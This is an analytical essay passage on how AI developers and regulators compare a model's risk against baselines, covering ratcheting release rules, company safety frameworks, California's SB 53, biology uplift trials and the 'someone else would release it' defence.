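Researchers still judge a model's risk against models already released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing open models with existing tools and closed models, but finds that most evaluations don't yet do this systematically. It also warns that a comparison on the day of release isn't enough, because people can later retrain an open model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

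### Ten releases that each add a little

When a model's risk is compared with that of technology already available, each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose ordinary tools create a risk of 10 units, and a rule lets developers release any model that adds at most 1 unit to the riskiest technology on the market. The first model could bring the risk to 11, the second to 12 and the tenth to 20, doubling the original risk even though every developer followed the rule.

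Other baselines would have stopped the series earlier. In the table, sources other than AI also become more useful to criminals, and the risk from those sources rises from 10 to 12 just before the fourth release.

| Rule | Highest risk allowed | Releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 above the riskiest technology available | No ceiling | All ten |
| At most 3 above the tools of a fixed year | 13 | The first three |
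| At most 3 above today's sources other than AI | 13, then 15 | The first five |
| An absolute limit of 12 | 12 | The first two |

The allowances of 3 and the limit of 12 are arbitrary, but only the top rule lets AI developers raise their own limit.

Each release raises the baseline for the next, which is feedback and not a circular argument. Each developer correctly measures the risk its own model adds, and doesn't have to assume that anyone was entitled to release a model. The mistake would be to infer from ten small additions that the total risk is small. A developer would be arguing in a circle if it said that its model was acceptable because similar models were on the market, and that those were acceptable because they were no worse than its own.

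Open models make the feedback harder to reverse. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a developer can't recall weights once people have copied them. If the fifth model is closed and turns out to be dangerous, its developer can withdraw it and return the risk to 14. If it is open, the baseline stays at 15 for later developers.

The other rules also have weaknesses. A fixed year gives a stable baseline, but over time it becomes less useful for judging what a new release would change. By 2035, a model that adds nothing to the software already on people's phones might look dangerous compared with the tools of 2021. The choice of year also needs a reason, since choosing a later one means excusing more of what developers have already done. Excluding AI models from the baseline avoids the feedback but, like a fixed year, ignores models that criminals can already use.

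An absolute limit on risk ignores the alternatives, which makes it the hardest rule to erode, but it could block a model that only repeats information found in any library. It also requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. People can defend that value judgment by weighing deaths against benefits, without first deciding whether a particular release harmed anyone.

### What the companies have promised

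OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It combines a fixed baseline with a moving one. To decide whether a model needs strong safeguards against biological or chemical misuse, OpenAI asks how much the model would help a novice compared with "tools available in 2021". However, OpenAI's response to the result can depend on what its rivals do.

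If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It would first have to rigorously confirm that such a release had happened. It would also have to publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

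Suppose one could score safeguards from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a careless rival at 40. The last condition would let OpenAI drop to 41. If every other developer adopted the same clause, they could all drop to 41 too. They would still score above the rival, but the least careful company would have set the standard for the rest. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI would apply it to a world that already contains the rival's model, and the word "meaningfully" leaves room for small increases that add up.

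Rivals' models can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause on rivals. Its internal safety group considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors, when deciding whether safeguards are good enough. The clause on rivals requires a public acknowledgement, but the provision on judging safeguards doesn't repeat that requirement.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI introduced it, and the clause still appears to be in force. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but by early December it had apparently not published a replacement.

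Anthropic's limit used to be closer to absolute. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy included a commitment to pause if those measures weren't ready in time. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy that separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from the measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

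The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, now lets the company defend a decision partly through marginal risk analysis. Anthropic can argue that its own systems' risks are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

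If Anthropic relies on that argument when the industry's absolute risk is high, the policy requires it to compare its models and safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must approve. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is limited. Publishing both figures is sensible because a reader who sees only the marginal one can't tell the second release in the table from the tenth.

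Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all competitors with similarly capable models can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions before going ahead. For one kind of weapons risk, it also uses a fixed baseline, a world with only "the best AI models as of 2023".

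Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. That complaint doesn't depend on how much risk the company's models add. People who relied on the pledge can object to a broken promise whatever competitors were doing, just like the translator whose client promised her five years of work. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a living document, so the strength of the complaint depends on how firm a promise it had made.

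Google DeepMind expressed a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It said that some precautions benefit society much less unless every relevant developer takes them, and that its own decision to take them might depend on whether others did.

### California's definition

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025, excludes other AI models from the baseline. It defines a catastrophic risk roughly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition leaves out risks from information if the public can already get substantially similar information "from a source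 other than a foundation model".

The definition doesn't count foundation models as sources for the baseline, so a developer can point to a textbook but not to a rival's chatbot. Further model releases would therefore not directly loosen the definition. But people post a great deal of AI-written text online, and a website is not a foundation model. If judges treat a page of such text as an independent source, AI models could still raise the baseline indirectly. Judges could avoid this by asking where the information on the page came from.

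The exception covers only information, so it wouldn't apply to a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself. The words "materially contribute" also weaken the defense that another model would have done the same, since a model can contribute to a disaster that would have happened anyway.

SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. It doesn't prohibit releasing models above a given level of risk. Developers can also define catastrophic risk differently in their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about legal compliance, says that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate documents. A company could therefore report a risk under California's baseline and still decide to release the model under its own baseline.

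### What the comparison group can use

To measure marginal risk, researchers often give some people an AI model and compare their work with that of people who don't have it. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet for finding information relevant to biological attacks.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a larger trial of practical skills, run in mid-2025, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks similar to those that misuse might require. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, but those differences were not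 statistically significant either.

Anthropic got a different result in May 2025 when it asked people to write plans for a dangerous biological task and had the plans graded. People with only the internet averaged 25%, those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and those who had the more capable Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. The groups were small, and the margins of error were more than ten points. Planning is also easier to help with than laboratory work, so the two trials don't contradict each other.

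Anthropic released the two models together, but Sonnet 4 can stand in for an older model to show how much depends on the comparison group:

| What the comparison group can use | Its score | Score with Opus 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet | 25 | 63 | 38 |
| The internet and Sonnet 4 | 42 | 63 | 21 |
| The internet and a rival model as good as Opus 4 (hypothetical) | 63 | 63 | 0 |

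Each of the three differences would be the correct answer to a different question. The difference of 38 measures how much AI has changed what a novice can plan. The difference of 21 measures what Opus 4 adds for someone who already has Sonnet 4, which is more relevant to whether Opus 4 should be released too.

A better-equipped comparison group also makes danger harder to detect. The number of participants a trial needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the difference it is designed to detect. Detecting a difference of 21 points takes about three times as many people as detecting one of 38, since (38/21)² ≈ 3.3. If each new model is tested only against the last one, in a trial of the usual size, every trial may find no significant difference while the total difference across models keeps growing.

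Even a control group limited to the internet will now be using AI unless researchers block the AI-written answers in search results. The best design would have three groups: one with the internet but no AI, one with older models, and one with the new model. That would cost more, but it would show both how much the new model adds beyond older ones and how much it adds beyond the internet alone. Much stronger models have appeared since mid-2025, so neither trial is a good guide to what current models add.

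### If someone else would have released it

A developer may admit that its model adds risk but say that a competitor would soon have released one just like it. This is a pre-emption defence, like that of the employer whose rival was about to automate.

The argument for taking competitors' models into account can be strong. If a competitor is three months behind, a developer that refuses to release its model delays the risk by three months. Software companies could use that time to fix vulnerabilities, but the developer gives up income, researchers and influence, and the public may end up with a model that has weaker safeguards. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive defended the company's change in policy by saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could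 slow down alone without regulation.

How much a developer achieves by refusing to release a model depends on what others would do. Suppose two competitors could build an equivalent model, and each independently has a 50% chance of releasing it if the developer refuses. The refusal then has a 25% chance of keeping such a model off the market. With nine such competitors, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

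That calculation assumes that the developer's choice doesn't affect its competitors. But a release shows them that the model can be built and that people will pay for it, and it puts pressure on them to keep up. Suppose it raises each of the two competitors' chances of following from 50% to 90%. The chance that at least one follows then rises from 75% to 99%. When one does, the developer can say this proves its point, although there was a one in four chance that neither would have gone ahead without its example. What competitors do after a release is therefore poor evidence of what they would have done without it. Plans, training runs or contracts from before the release would be better evidence.

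The competitor's model also has to be equivalent to the developer's own. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that when many companies can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously", because misuse and loss of control depend on each developer's care. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, can use this as a reason for careful companies to stay at the frontier. But the more it matters who the developer is, the weaker a company's claim that someone else would have released the same thing. Only a careful developer can claim that its model is safer than the one that would have replaced it.

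The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this kind of excuse in a 1975 essay, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, 100 bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next time, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, but all the villagers go hungry as before. A rule that lets each developer add a small amount of risk has the same defect.

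Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. If Parfit is right, a developer can't conclude that a release was permissible just because it made no difference. But his principle doesn't show that a lone refusal would make anyone safer. The bandit who stays at home saves each villager one bean, but a developer might prevent no harm at all by withholding a model that competitors would replace exactly. The principle gives developers a stronger reason to support an agreement that would bind all of them than to refuse alone, since the agreement could prevent all of the harm.

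Suppose two developers each follow the rule "release if and only if the other will". Both follow it if they both release, and also if they both hold back, so the rule can't justify either outcome, any more than Felix Cohen's trade-name rule could. This undermines the claim that other companies' risks are unavoidable. Each developer may be unable to change what the other does, but together they could avoid both releases. The industry's reasoning would be circular if it defended its total risk by saying that each company had to release because the others were releasing.

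Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions is one way to move from the worse outcome to the better one. But the promise is fragile. It applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained catastrophic risk, so a single careless or secretive company would be enough to stop it from applying.

What the decision-maker can change gives an independent reason for choosing between the two baselines. A developer acting alone has to take its competitors' existing models as given, so marginal risk is relevant to its decision, provided it allows for its own influence on what they do next. A legislature that can bind all ten developers can prevent all ten releases, so it should compare ten releases with none and count 10 units of added risk instead of 1. Most legislatures are somewhere in between, because they can't bind foreign developers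 and no law can recall open models that people have already downloaded.
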